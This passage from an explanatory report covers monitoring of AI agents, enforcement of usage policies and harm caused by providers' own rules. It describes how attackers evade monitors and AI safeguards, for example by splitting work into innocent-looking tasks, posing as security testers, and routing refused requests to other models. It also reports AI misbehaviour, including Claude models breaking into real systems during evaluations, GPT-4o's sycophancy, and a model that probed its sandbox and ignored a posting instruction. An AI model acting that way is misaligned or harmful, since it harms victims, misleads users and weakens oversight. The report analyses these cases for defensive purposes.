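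The second check makes human review manageable. If a person needs 15 minutes per run, reading all 10,095 alarms from the first monitor would take about 315 people working eight hours a day. Reading the 186 that remain after the second check would take six. The second check can also be slow and expensive, because it examines only about 0.1% of the traffic. Even if it costs 100 times as much per run as the first monitor, it adds only about 10% to monitoring costs.

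The second check also discards real cases. Of the about 14 harmful runs that never reach a person, the first monitor missed five and the second check discarded the rest. A provider that measures only its first monitor would therefore overestimate how many harmful runs its staff see.

The example assumes that the provider knows these rates and that they stay constant. In practice, nobody knows how many harmful runs there were, because the missed ones trigger no alarm. An attacker who learns what the monitor looks for can also push the detection rate below 95%. The example also assumes that the second check does well on the runs that the first wrongly flagged. If both programs are similar models, they may make similar mistakes. If the second check kept 30% of the false alarms instead of 1%, staff would face 3,000 of them a day.

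The provider's response to an alarm matters as much as the number of alarms. If the provider asks users to confirm whenever the first monitor raises an alarm, it will annoy about 10,000 harmless customers a day. Automatically banning the flagged accounts would be far worse.

Srikumar and Nguyen suggest borrowing from cybersecurity, where companies limit the cost of logs by recording only a sample of network traffic, such as one packet in 1,000. Sampling works for common faults, but on the same figures, a sample of one run in 1,000 would include a harmful run only once every ten days on average. The researchers' other suggestion, logging less detail about each run, would work better for finding rare harm. A provider could record every payment and deletion and drop some routine steps, although a dropped step might be the one where the agent read a page with hidden instructions.

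### How accurate monitors are

Researchers at the Shanghai laboratory built AgentDoG, a family of small models that read a whole run and label it unsafe if any step is unsafe, and safe otherwise. They trained the models on artificial runs. For each run, a program chose where the danger would come from, how the agent would fail and what harm would follow, and then language models played the user, the agent and the tools.

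The team tested AgentDoG on ATBench, a set of 500 artificial runs, half of them unsafe. The runs used tools that did not appear in AgentDoG's training material. Four language models voted on the correct label for each run. People then checked every run on which the four disagreed and a fifth of the others. The best version of AgentDoG labelled 92.8% of the runs correctly and caught 95.6% of the unsafe ones.

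Several older monitors caught fewer than 20% of the unsafe runs, and one, LlamaGuard3-8B, caught 6.8%. Their developers built them mainly to check single messages or short conversations, and they often missed an unsafe step in the middle of a run. A deployer that uses a chatbot filter to monitor an agent may therefore have much less protection than it thinks.

In *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), the laboratory reported that the original AgentDoG's accuracy fell to 64.0% on a newer version of ATBench with 1,000 runs. Its successor, also with four billion parameters, reached 72.4%, close to the 73.7% of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4. A variant trained to diagnose runs as well as label them reached 78.4%.

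Accuracy on a set that is half unsafe is a poor measure of false alarms in real traffic. The papers also report each model's precision, which is the share of its alarms that are true. Readers can use this to calculate how many harmless runs each model wrongly flagged.

| Monitor | Test set | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AgentDoG** | ATBench, 500 runs | 95.6% | 10% |
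| **AgentDoG** | Newer ATBench, 1,000 runs | 88.9% | 61% |
| **AgentDoG 1.5** | Newer ATBench, 1,000 runs | 80.3% | 35% |
| **AgentDoG 1.5, diagnostic variant** | Newer ATBench, 1,000 runs | 75.7% | 19% |
| **GPT-5.4** | Newer ATBench, 1,000 runs | 87.1% | 40% |

A monitor that flagged 19% of 10 million harmless runs a day would raise 1.9 million false alarms. Real traffic should produce far fewer, because many of ATBench's safe runs contain an attack that the agent noticed and resisted, and these are hard to tell from successful attacks. Most everyday tasks, such as booking a hotel, involve no attack. Still, none of the false-alarm rates in these results is close to the 0.1% in the worked example, and the test was too small to confirm a rate that low. The newer set has 503 safe runs, so even a monitor that raised no false alarms on them could have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%,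 by the same calculation that applies to clean test runs.

The models are also better at detecting unsafe runs than at explaining what went wrong. AgentDoG 1.5 correctly identified the source of the danger in 75.2% of unsafe runs, but identified how the agent had failed in only 27.5%. In most cases, an investigator would still have to work that out from the run itself.

### What people notice and monitors miss

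Monitors for cloud services have a longer record than monitors for agents. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed Microsoft's records of service failures from June 2020 to February 2024. They found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. False alarms were also more common in generative AI services, at 11.0% of incidents compared with 3.8%.

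The study offers two explanations. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from ones for other kinds of software. One monitor in the study raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. It would detect a broken server but not a model that promptly returns a wrong answer, because that call still succeeds. It was often users who reported such answers. Incidents in the AI services also took longer to fix than those in other services, and the researchers connect this to the human reports, which often reached the wrong team first.

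These incidents were failures of Microsoft's services, such as slow responses, rather than harmful actions by agents, so the 38.3% does not apply directly to agents. Monitors probably missed a larger share than that, since the records include only incidents that somebody noticed. A wrong booking is more like a wrong answer than a broken server, because the airline's website works, the payment succeeds and every technical measure looks normal. The customer may well be the first to notice the mistake.

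### What companies disclose about their monitoring

Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety and security frameworks of 11 AI developers for what they say about monitoring after release. Six explicitly describe monitoring their models' output: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI. The other five, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are vague or give no operational detail. Seven of the 11 describe monitoring users, six describe a channel for reporting problems, and about half describe a dedicated process for investigating incidents.

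The survey covers only what companies put in one type of document, a limitation noted in the survey itself. For example, it lists Anthropic as not mentioning user monitoring, although Anthropic has described elsewhere how it looks for misuse across accounts. A company can also do less than its framework promises. The survey is therefore best read as a measure of how little an outsider can learn from these documents, which contain hardly anything that would let a customer estimate how much harm a monitor misses.

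Anthropic has published more than most providers. An appendix to its August *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own use of its models, with separate parts on reviewing runs afterwards and on blocking actions. In October, METR published a review of the report's section on misalignment (roughly, models acting against their developers' intentions). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

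The review also gives a reason for caution about published accounts of monitoring. METR had received an internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues, who described their review as relatively lightweight, worked only from that internal report and did not test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but METR said that nothing was redacted and no conclusions changed. The review mostly covers Anthropic's own use of its models. Anthropic judged catastrophic harm from customers' use less likely, but only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Outside tests of monitors can find gaps that a company's staff have missed. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) draws on its study of monitoring at Anthropic,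 Google, Meta and OpenAI.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the same document, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. He pointed out that the company had not noticed the unintended internet access in its cybersecurity evaluations until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. The objection is fair, because Anthropic already had the transcripts but nobody had searched them for signs of that access.

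A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in a classifier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Cloud engineers guard against such gaps with regular automatic checks that a service still responds. A provider could similarly give its monitor a few known harmful runs every day and confirm that it flags them.

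### Privacy and how long to keep logs

An agent's logs can contain more personal information than a chatbot's. To book the Denver trip, the agent may read the user's calendar, search an inbox for a loyalty number and enter a passport number on a form. Sidhu and colleagues argue that monitoring user data requires either informed consent or rigorous anonymisation. Consent is difficult with agents because the user cannot give it on behalf of the friends and colleagues whose emails the agent reads.

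How long providers should keep logs is disputed, and there are good arguments on both sides. Investigators want logs kept for a long time because some harm becomes visible only over months. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January and came to light in August, so the company would have found nothing if it had deleted its transcripts after 30 days. Those transcripts came from its own tests, however. Keeping customers' data for seven months puts those customers at risk, because an intruder could steal any stored log or an employee could misuse it, and nearly all of the people in the logs have done nothing wrong.

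Some business customers, such as hospitals and law firms, want the provider to agree to keep none of their inputs and outputs. The provider can still run live checks, because the text has to pass through the model anyway, and it can run a second check if it does so immediately. But it cannot search old runs for a newly discovered problem or compare this week's runs with last month's, unless it keeps at least a record of past alarms. It may also be unable to show a customer why it raised a false alarm.

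A fraudster would also benefit from no-retention terms, so a provider has reason to check who the customer is before offering them, and to require the customer to keep logs and monitor its own agents. This arrangement protects the privacy of the hospital's patients from the provider, but the provider then relies on the hospital to notice harm.

Analysing conversations in aggregate is a possible compromise. Anthropic, for example, uses summaries to detect influence campaigns, which lets it look for patterns without having staff read each conversation. Customers can still object that a program reads everything. Sidhu and colleagues also cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information from data that an organisation has aggregated or stripped of names. For example, a summary about the only fertility clinic in a small town may identify its patients fairly well.

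Summaries also lose details that an investigator needs. "The user booked a hotel in Denver" is an accurate summary even if the agent chose a Denver in the wrong state. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting little data conflicts with being able to trace what happened, and they do not think a company can fully do both. Srikumar and Nguyen want the industry to agree on a common format for agents' logs, with rules from the start on what companies record, who may see it and how long they keep it.

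Such rules would need to cover what happens when a pattern in anonymous data leads a provider to suspect someone. A provider may learn from summaries that a group of accounts is running a scam, but it has to identify the accounts before it can warn or stop the people responsible. It could keep the link between summaries and accounts under separate control, and let investigators use it only after recording a reason.

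## Enforcing usage policies against misuse

Misuse occurs when a person directs an agent to do something that the provider's usage policy forbids. Suppose a booking agent pays for a hotel with a card that does not belong to the user. If the user typed in a stolen number, that is misuse. If the agent picked the wrong card from a family's shared account, it is an accident. If a prompt injection on a hotel's web page made the agent use the card, an attacker has hijacked the agent. The charge looks the same in all three cases, but the provider should act against the user only for misuse. After an accident, the provider should fix the agent, and after a hijacking it should help the user, who is a victim.

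The run usually shows whether an instruction came from the user or from a web page, but not whether the person using the account is its owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The hacker's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners. Banning the owners would have punished the victims of the theft, so in such cases a provider should cancel the key and tell the owner.

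### From a blocked request to a ban

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to do gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for months. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties, which can help people develop vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous.

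The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request. Anthropic's investigators still investigated further because the application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military research institute.

Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform disguised its users' locations and sent their requests through a service with no-retention terms, which hid the content from Anthropic. But its developers also used Claude outside that service, through resellers and false accounts, where investigators could presumably read more of the content.

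The scientists' intent was harder to judge. Anthropic does not assert that they meant any harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. The platform's developers left clearer evidence of intent, since they built a mechanism that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Evading the regional restrictions was also a breach in itself, whatever the research was for. Anthropic gave regional evasion as the reason for the ban in two other biology cases in the same report. That reason is convenient, but it leaves unclear what the company would do about a scientist in a supported country who made the same requests.

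Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that had relayed the requests, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks it was using new consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the scientists still reached Claude through partners with no-retention terms. The developer also changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developer had described the task as reducing excessive refusals.

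Anthropic says it is still banning accounts as it finds them and using the case to improve its detection. The bans disrupted the platform but did not shut it down, and the research on the virus continued.

### Which action fits which breach

| Action | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal** | The policy forbids the request, but the user may have misunderstood or may not try again | The user can rephrase the request or try another model |
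| **Warning** | The breach is minor and the customer may not know the rule | A deliberate offender learns that the provider has noticed |
| **Reduced access** | One ability causes the problem, such as sending email | Honest work that needs the ability also stops |
| **Suspension** | Harm may be continuing and investigators need time | An innocent customer's business may come to a halt |
| **Ban** | There is strong evidence of serious or repeated misuse | The user may return under another name |
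| **Referral to authorities** | Other people would remain in danger after a ban | The police may act against someone on mistaken evidence |

When deciding how to respond to suspected misuse, a provider should consider how severe the harm could be, how likely it is that the customer is misusing the agent, and how much the response would harm an innocent customer. Let q be the probability of misuse, H the harm that the response would prevent if so, and C the harm it would do to an innocent customer. The response does more good than harm on average if qH is greater than (1 − q)C, or equivalently if q is greater than C / (C + H).

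Suppose the misuse would cause $20,000 of harm. If an hour's suspension would cost an innocent travel company $200, the provider should suspend the account when the probability of misuse is above about 1%. If a permanent ban would cost the company $50,000, the provider should ban it only when the probability is above 71%. Real harms are harder to price, and some, such as an innocent person's arrest, should not be traded against money. But the calculation shows why a provider can pause a run on fairly weak evidence and should have a person review the case before a ban. Wrongful bans are common enough to need their own safeguards.

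Anthropic uses a risk score from 0 to 100 to compare accounts that it has banned for cyber misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes the score as the sum of three components: the threat the person poses, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional cybersecurity formulas multiply their components, so the result is zero if any component is zero. Anthropic chose addition to notice cases such as an inexperienced user with no malicious intent who accidentally produces working attack code that can spread by itself.

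This is a sensible way to decide which cases deserve attention but would be a poor basis for bans, because someone who meant no harm could score higher than a would-be criminal who achieved little.

### The espionage campaign of autumn 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. It estimated that the agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

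The operators had divided the work into tasks that each looked legitimate. They also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. This got the campaign past the safeguards at first, but its sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

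Banning accounts one by one alerts the operators, who may move to accounts that investigators have not yet found. Waiting would have given Anthropic a fuller picture, but the agents would have kept breaking into other organisations' systems, so Anthropic was probably right not to wait.

Investigations are too slow to be the main way of stopping an agent, though. According to CyberInsider, Google found that one criminal using a group of agents took less than six hours to build and launch a large operation to steal login details. Anthropic has since given its most capable models live checks that block individual requests for prohibited activity, such as developing ransomware.

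The espionage report leaves out much that an outsider would need to check it. It contains no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that other organisations can look for in their own systems. It also does not name the victims or give the number of accounts. It does not give the campaign's start date, so readers cannot work out how long Anthropic took to notice it. Victims may have good reasons to stay anonymous, but the lack of indicators is harder to defend, because other possible targets could have used them. Anthropic's September 2026 report does list domains and network addresses for some of its cases.

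### What Anthropic and Google reported in 2026

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues published an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They mapped each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. The share of accounts with a risk score of medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

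They also found that the number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. The espionage group used 30 techniques and received the maximum risk score of 100, yet several low-risk accounts had used more than 30. The group stood out because its agents carried out one stage of an attack after another with little human direction. Anthropic is therefore developing monitors to detect such sustained activity.

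Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts from those that Anthropic banned in the period because there was enough detail to classify each account's activity. An account that Anthropic closed after one forbidden request would probably not qualify, so the percentages describe well-documented misuse and may not hold for the other banned accounts.

Anthropic's September report covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which is training a model on another model's output. Only one case, which involved distillation, used Anthropic's most capable model classes, Fable and Mythos. This may mean the safeguards on these models deter misuse, or that people who misuse these models hide it better.

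The largest case by volume was a distillation campaign that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba. It involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such cases because it competes with the companies it accuses.

Google can look for misuse in more places than Anthropic can. According to CyberInsider, Google's reports draw on the work of Mandiant, its incident-response business, as well as on its own platforms. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of both Gemini and tools that Google does not make. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google's researchers found a server, left exposed by its operator, containing an AI system for attacking computers that lacked the latest security updates. The server also held data stolen from victims,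 which is direct evidence of harm that an AI company's own logs often lack. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", but on its own scale, attacks are not yet fully autonomous. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, an article for The Hill, reports that the threat has reached "Stage 5", in which AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. This means there is still a person to identify and ban. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, also said that attackers mostly exploit known, unfixed weaknesses, only faster and on a larger scale. If so, organisations can prevent many of these attacks by installing updates promptly, whichever model the attacker uses.

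Google uses classifiers and protections inside the model to counter misuse of Gemini, and it disables malicious accounts. According to SecurityBrief, Google has also used what it learned from disrupted campaigns to improve its models' safety systems.

### When honest work looks like an attack

Suppose a bank hires a security researcher to test its website. The researcher asks an agent to find weak points, try common passwords and see how far an intruder could get. A criminal would ask for the same things. The bank's permission makes the researcher's work legitimate, but the provider cannot see that permission in the run.

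A user's stated purpose is weak evidence of their intent. The espionage group claimed to work for security firms, and iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes attackers who posed as students in capture-the-flag competitions, where contestants break into practice systems. Even a genuine record of security work does not prove that a user's intent is legitimate. Anthropic describes an attacker who claimed to have earned rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies they had broken into and extorted.

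Refusing all such requests would leave defenders without a tool that attackers can find elsewhere. A provider could allow work on practice systems and on the user's own code, but ask for proof of permission before an agent touches somebody else's live system. For example, the bank could post a code from the provider on its website, as site owners already do to prove ownership to search engines. This would stop a stranger from getting an agent to attack the bank by claiming to work for it, but it would not cover every test, since a bank's systems often depend on suppliers who have not given permission.

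### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

Anthropic's September report describes a procurement manager in Russia who used Claude to request prices, draft tender documents and look up suppliers of goods with both civilian and military uses. Each of these requests looked ordinary, but the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

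Some misuse can't be recognised from a single conversation. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on its dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to keep chatting once they used up their allowance. The studio's system prompt resembled one for an ordinary companion chatbot, and neither the deception nor the charges were visible in any conversation. To recognise the fraud, Anthropic would have needed to combine evidence from many accounts and from the apps themselves.

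In distillation cases, Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together. This makes it harder to evade a ban by splitting work across accounts, but it also makes a mistaken link more damaging. One account in the biology cases belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so a forbidden request from it would be weak evidence about any particular customer.

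Even when a provider has linked accounts correctly, it can be hard to decide which ones to ban. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a group of freelancers who were writing software for armed drones, but eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work. The company says it banned accounts associated with the group, but doesn't say whether it banned all nine. Banning them all makes sense if the same people could simply continue on the other eight, but it would be unfair to a colleague who knew nothing about the drones. A provider should have several independent signs that the same people control the accounts before it bans one for its connections alone.

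### Banned users who come back

When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A provider can make new accounts harder to obtain, for example by checking payment cards more carefully, or limit what new customers can do, but these measures won't keep out a well-funded organisation for long.

Users can also switch to a weaker model from the same provider. A researcher planning bird flu experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, all on models from Anthropic's weakest class, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked such work. Anthropic estimates that the researcher received mainly clerical help. If that is right, the safeguards reduced the danger but did not stop the misuse.

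Other users switch to a competitor's model. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards. How well one company's enforcement works therefore depends partly on its competitors' safeguards. Sharing intelligence helps, and Anthropic says it told other AI companies how the dating-app studio had used their models. But a shared list of suspects would also spread mistakes, and one false accusation could shut a person out of every major service.

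If a user runs an open-weight model on their own computers, there may be nobody monitoring it. A developer in China who used Claude to build software for electronic warfare was already running a self-hosted model too, and could keep using that model after a ban from Claude.

A provider should cut off a user who is misusing its model, even if the user will find a worse tool elsewhere. Some people argue that bans are counterproductive because a provider can no longer watch a user it has expelled, but to keep watching, it has to keep serving a model that may be helping with the harm. A short delay can be justified only if investigators are about to identify victims or other accounts and the agent can do little damage in the meantime.

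### Identity checks

When Anthropic detects signs of unauthorised resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail to do so. The check makes a ban harder to evade, because a banned user then needs another person's identity documents as well as a new email address.

One objection to identity checks is the risk to privacy. A provider that collects passport scans becomes a target for thieves, and a journalist or dissident may have good reason not to attach their name to a record of private conversations. Some honest people also lack the right documents, and a provider that bans everyone who does not pass will ban them along with the fraudsters.

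Critics can also point out that determined criminals get past identity checks. Anthropic describes one who used automated tools to pass checks on exchanges and marketplaces. The criminal also lured victims into completing a genuine check and then took over the verified session. Passing a check shows that somebody with valid papers took part, but somebody else may be using the agent. A criminal with a stolen API key doesn't have to pass a check if the key's owner has already passed, as may often be the case.

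Identity checks don't reveal what users intend either, since the scientists in the biology cases were real scientists. The checks are most useful against people who need many accounts, such as resellers, and much less useful against a single professional with a genuine passport. A provider could limit the intrusion by asking for identification only when it sees signs of abuse, and by using an outside firm that confirms the result without sharing the documents. It should also offer people who fail the check another way to prove their identity.

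### Vetted access for professionals

Some providers give approved professionals access to capabilities they restrict for everyone else. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for example, lets people who defend computer systems continue work that the company's safeguards might otherwise block.

Anthropic also concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because highly technical requests do not reliably reveal the user's intent. In two of its cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, which could lead to new medicines or to new poisons. The classifier mostly let the work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons. A stricter classifier would also have blocked researchers looking for painkillers.

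The argument about the limits of classifiers is convincing, but vetting has limits too. Vetting based on employers and credentials will favour people at large institutions over independent researchers and students, who may be just as honest. It also lets a private company decide who may do certain kinds of science with its models, while the company earns money from the people it approves.

Work at a respectable institution can still have a harmful purpose. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive science. Background checks on those researchers would not have revealed the programme's purpose, because they did not know it themselves.

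Attackers also target approved accounts. According to Anthropic, some groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One attacker seeking access to an unreleased Claude model went after roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The attacker did not gain access to the model but stole API keys from one vendor.

A provider should therefore approve people for a particular kind of work and a limited period, and keep monitoring them after approval. Monitoring conflicts with the terms many professional customers want, under which the provider retains none of their data. Anthropic thinks that safe access to a model's advanced biological abilities requires keeping at least some data, so a laboratory that refuses data retention may not get access to those abilities.

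### What published cases cannot show

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic acknowledges that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. Striking examples from seven harm areas do not show which kind of misuse is most common, or whether misuse is growing faster than use. A company may also prefer cases that support its views on policy or make its models look powerful.

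Outsiders can rarely check the details. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is partly fair. Other organisations can look for the network addresses listed in the September report, but they cannot confirm who was behind an account or what Claude contributed.

According to the report, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Figures that include harmless cases give a better sense of proportion than a list of the worst ones. It would help to know how many of the 35 efforts Anthropic acted against.

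Reports omit undetected misuse, but a company could estimate it by comparing two ways of finding abusive accounts. Suppose automated monitors find 200 such accounts, investigators following outside tips find 50, and 20 accounts are on both lists. The monitors caught 20 of the investigators' 50, or 40%. If they caught the same share of all abusive accounts, there were about 500 in total, of which the company found 230 and missed about 270.

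The estimate is reliable only if the two methods work independently. Both will tend to catch careless people, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. To check the estimate, the company could pay testers to misuse its agents under supervision and count how many the monitors and investigators catch. Neither method would show what banned users did next on another company's model, so researchers would need records from both companies to find out.

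## Harm caused by a provider's own rules

Suppose a provider tells its booking agent to give the ambulance number and end the session whenever a customer mentions a medical emergency. A customer in Denver asks the agent to move her flight home earlier because her father has had a stroke. The agent follows this rule, and by the time she reaches the airline by phone, somebody else has taken the last seat. Neither she nor the agent broke a rule, but she would have been on the plane if the provider had told the agent to give the number and then keep helping her.

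Harm of this kind has no settled name, but it can be called policy-induced harm. It occurs when people and software follow a provider's rule, and a different rule would have prevented or reduced it. The rule may be an instruction to the model, a behaviour the provider rewards in training, or a rule about users, such as when to close an account. In machine learning, "policy" also means an agent's learned way of choosing its next action, and a model's learned policy can conflict with the company's written one.

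Harm caused by a provider's own rules differs from misuse, in which a user breaks a rule, and from malfunction, in which the agent breaks one, for example by buying a non-refundable ticket after the provider told it not to. It also needs different remedies, because banning users doesn't correct a provider's bad instruction, and training the model to follow instructions more reliably can make that instruction more harmful.

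*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) identifies six ways in which AI leads to harm, based on more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database. The three intentional ones are systems designed to do harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The three unintentional ones are failures of the AI, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which results from using a system in a particular setting. Policy-induced harm overlaps most with integration harm because neither requires a malfunction, but it comes specifically from a rule that the provider can change.

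Hoffmann warns that the database may contain too few cases of integration harm, because it relies on journalists and such harm is less spectacular than misuse. Wrongful refusals are even less newsworthy, so the best-documented cases of policy-induced harm are a poor guide to which kinds are common. Most of these cases also involve chatbots rather than agents.

### Old instructions in Grok's prompt

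On 7 July 2025, xAI updated the code behind Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. The update restored outdated instructions. One of them led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Grok publicly made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

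On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", partly blaming users who had manipulated it. After investigating, xAI attributed the problem to the update rather than the underlying model. The company removed the old code and said it would publish the new system prompt. If xAI's later account is right, Grok was following its instructions when it copied users' tone.

The case fits the definition awkwardly because xAI did not intend the old instructions to apply, and someone could reasonably call it a malfunction of xAI's release process. But a model cannot tell a current instruction from one its developer forgot to delete, and the lack of intent did not reduce the harm to people who read the posts. A provider therefore has to track every rule that reaches the model, including those it thinks it has retired.

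Grok 4, a newer model, had a different problem that month. When users asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it inferred that it should agree with xAI or Musk and searched X for Musk's views, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). By 15 July xAI had changed the system prompt to discourage this. By xAI's account, nobody had instructed the model to do this, so the problem was closer to a malfunction than to harm caused by the company's rules, even though xAI fixed it by changing a rule.

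Earlier, in February 2025, users noticed that Grok's published system prompt included an instruction to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee for the change, said the company had reverted it as soon as people pointed it out, and concluded that "the system is working as it should". That is generous, since the public was doing a review that xAI should have done before the change took effect. Publishing prompts is still an easy way to catch bad instructions, provided that the published text includes everything the model receives, which it did not in July, when the old instructions came in through other code.

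An agent that spends money could harm thousands of customers if its provider took 16 hours to switch it off. Suppose an outdated instruction tells a booking agent to accept any cancellation terms. At 10 million runs a day, the agent would complete about 6.7 million runs in that time. If one run in 1,000 ended in a non-refundable purchase that the customer would have refused, about 6,700 people would have lost money.

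### Rewarding what users like

It is harder to see what a company has rewarded in training than what it has written in an instruction. In reinforcement learning, the company has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

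OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but that together, in the company's early assessment, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. The newsletter Platformer later wrote that ChatGPT's flattery that month had pushed users into harmful spirals of delusion. Neither example shows how many people the update harmed.

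In testing before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the good results and released the update.

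OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The sycophancy case belongs under policy-induced harm because OpenAI chose both the training rewards and the grounds for release, and a different choice of either could have prevented the harm. The model did malfunction by the standard of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written statement of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. But it did well by the standard OpenAI used in training, because it gave flattering answers that users rated highly.

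OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the measurements look good. That promise will be hardest to keep when users love a new model and only a couple of testers object. The company also promised to test for sycophancy, offer volunteers a trial phase, and announce even subtle updates. Its account is unusually candid, and Willison (2025), who had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", compared this one to a good postmortem of a service outage.

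### Agents that followed instructions

Two agent cases from 2026 come close to the definition. The Claude models that got into other organisations' systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations had been wrongly told in their instructions that they were in a closed simulation, so attacking the machines they found seemed to be the task. An instruction to confirm that each target belonged to the test might have prevented the intrusions.

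The model that published its results on GitHub is a weaker example. OpenAI had trained it to persist with difficult tasks, which may help explain why it spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox. But the model also broke an instruction to post only on Slack, so the episode was partly a malfunction.

### Stopping an agent between payment and booking

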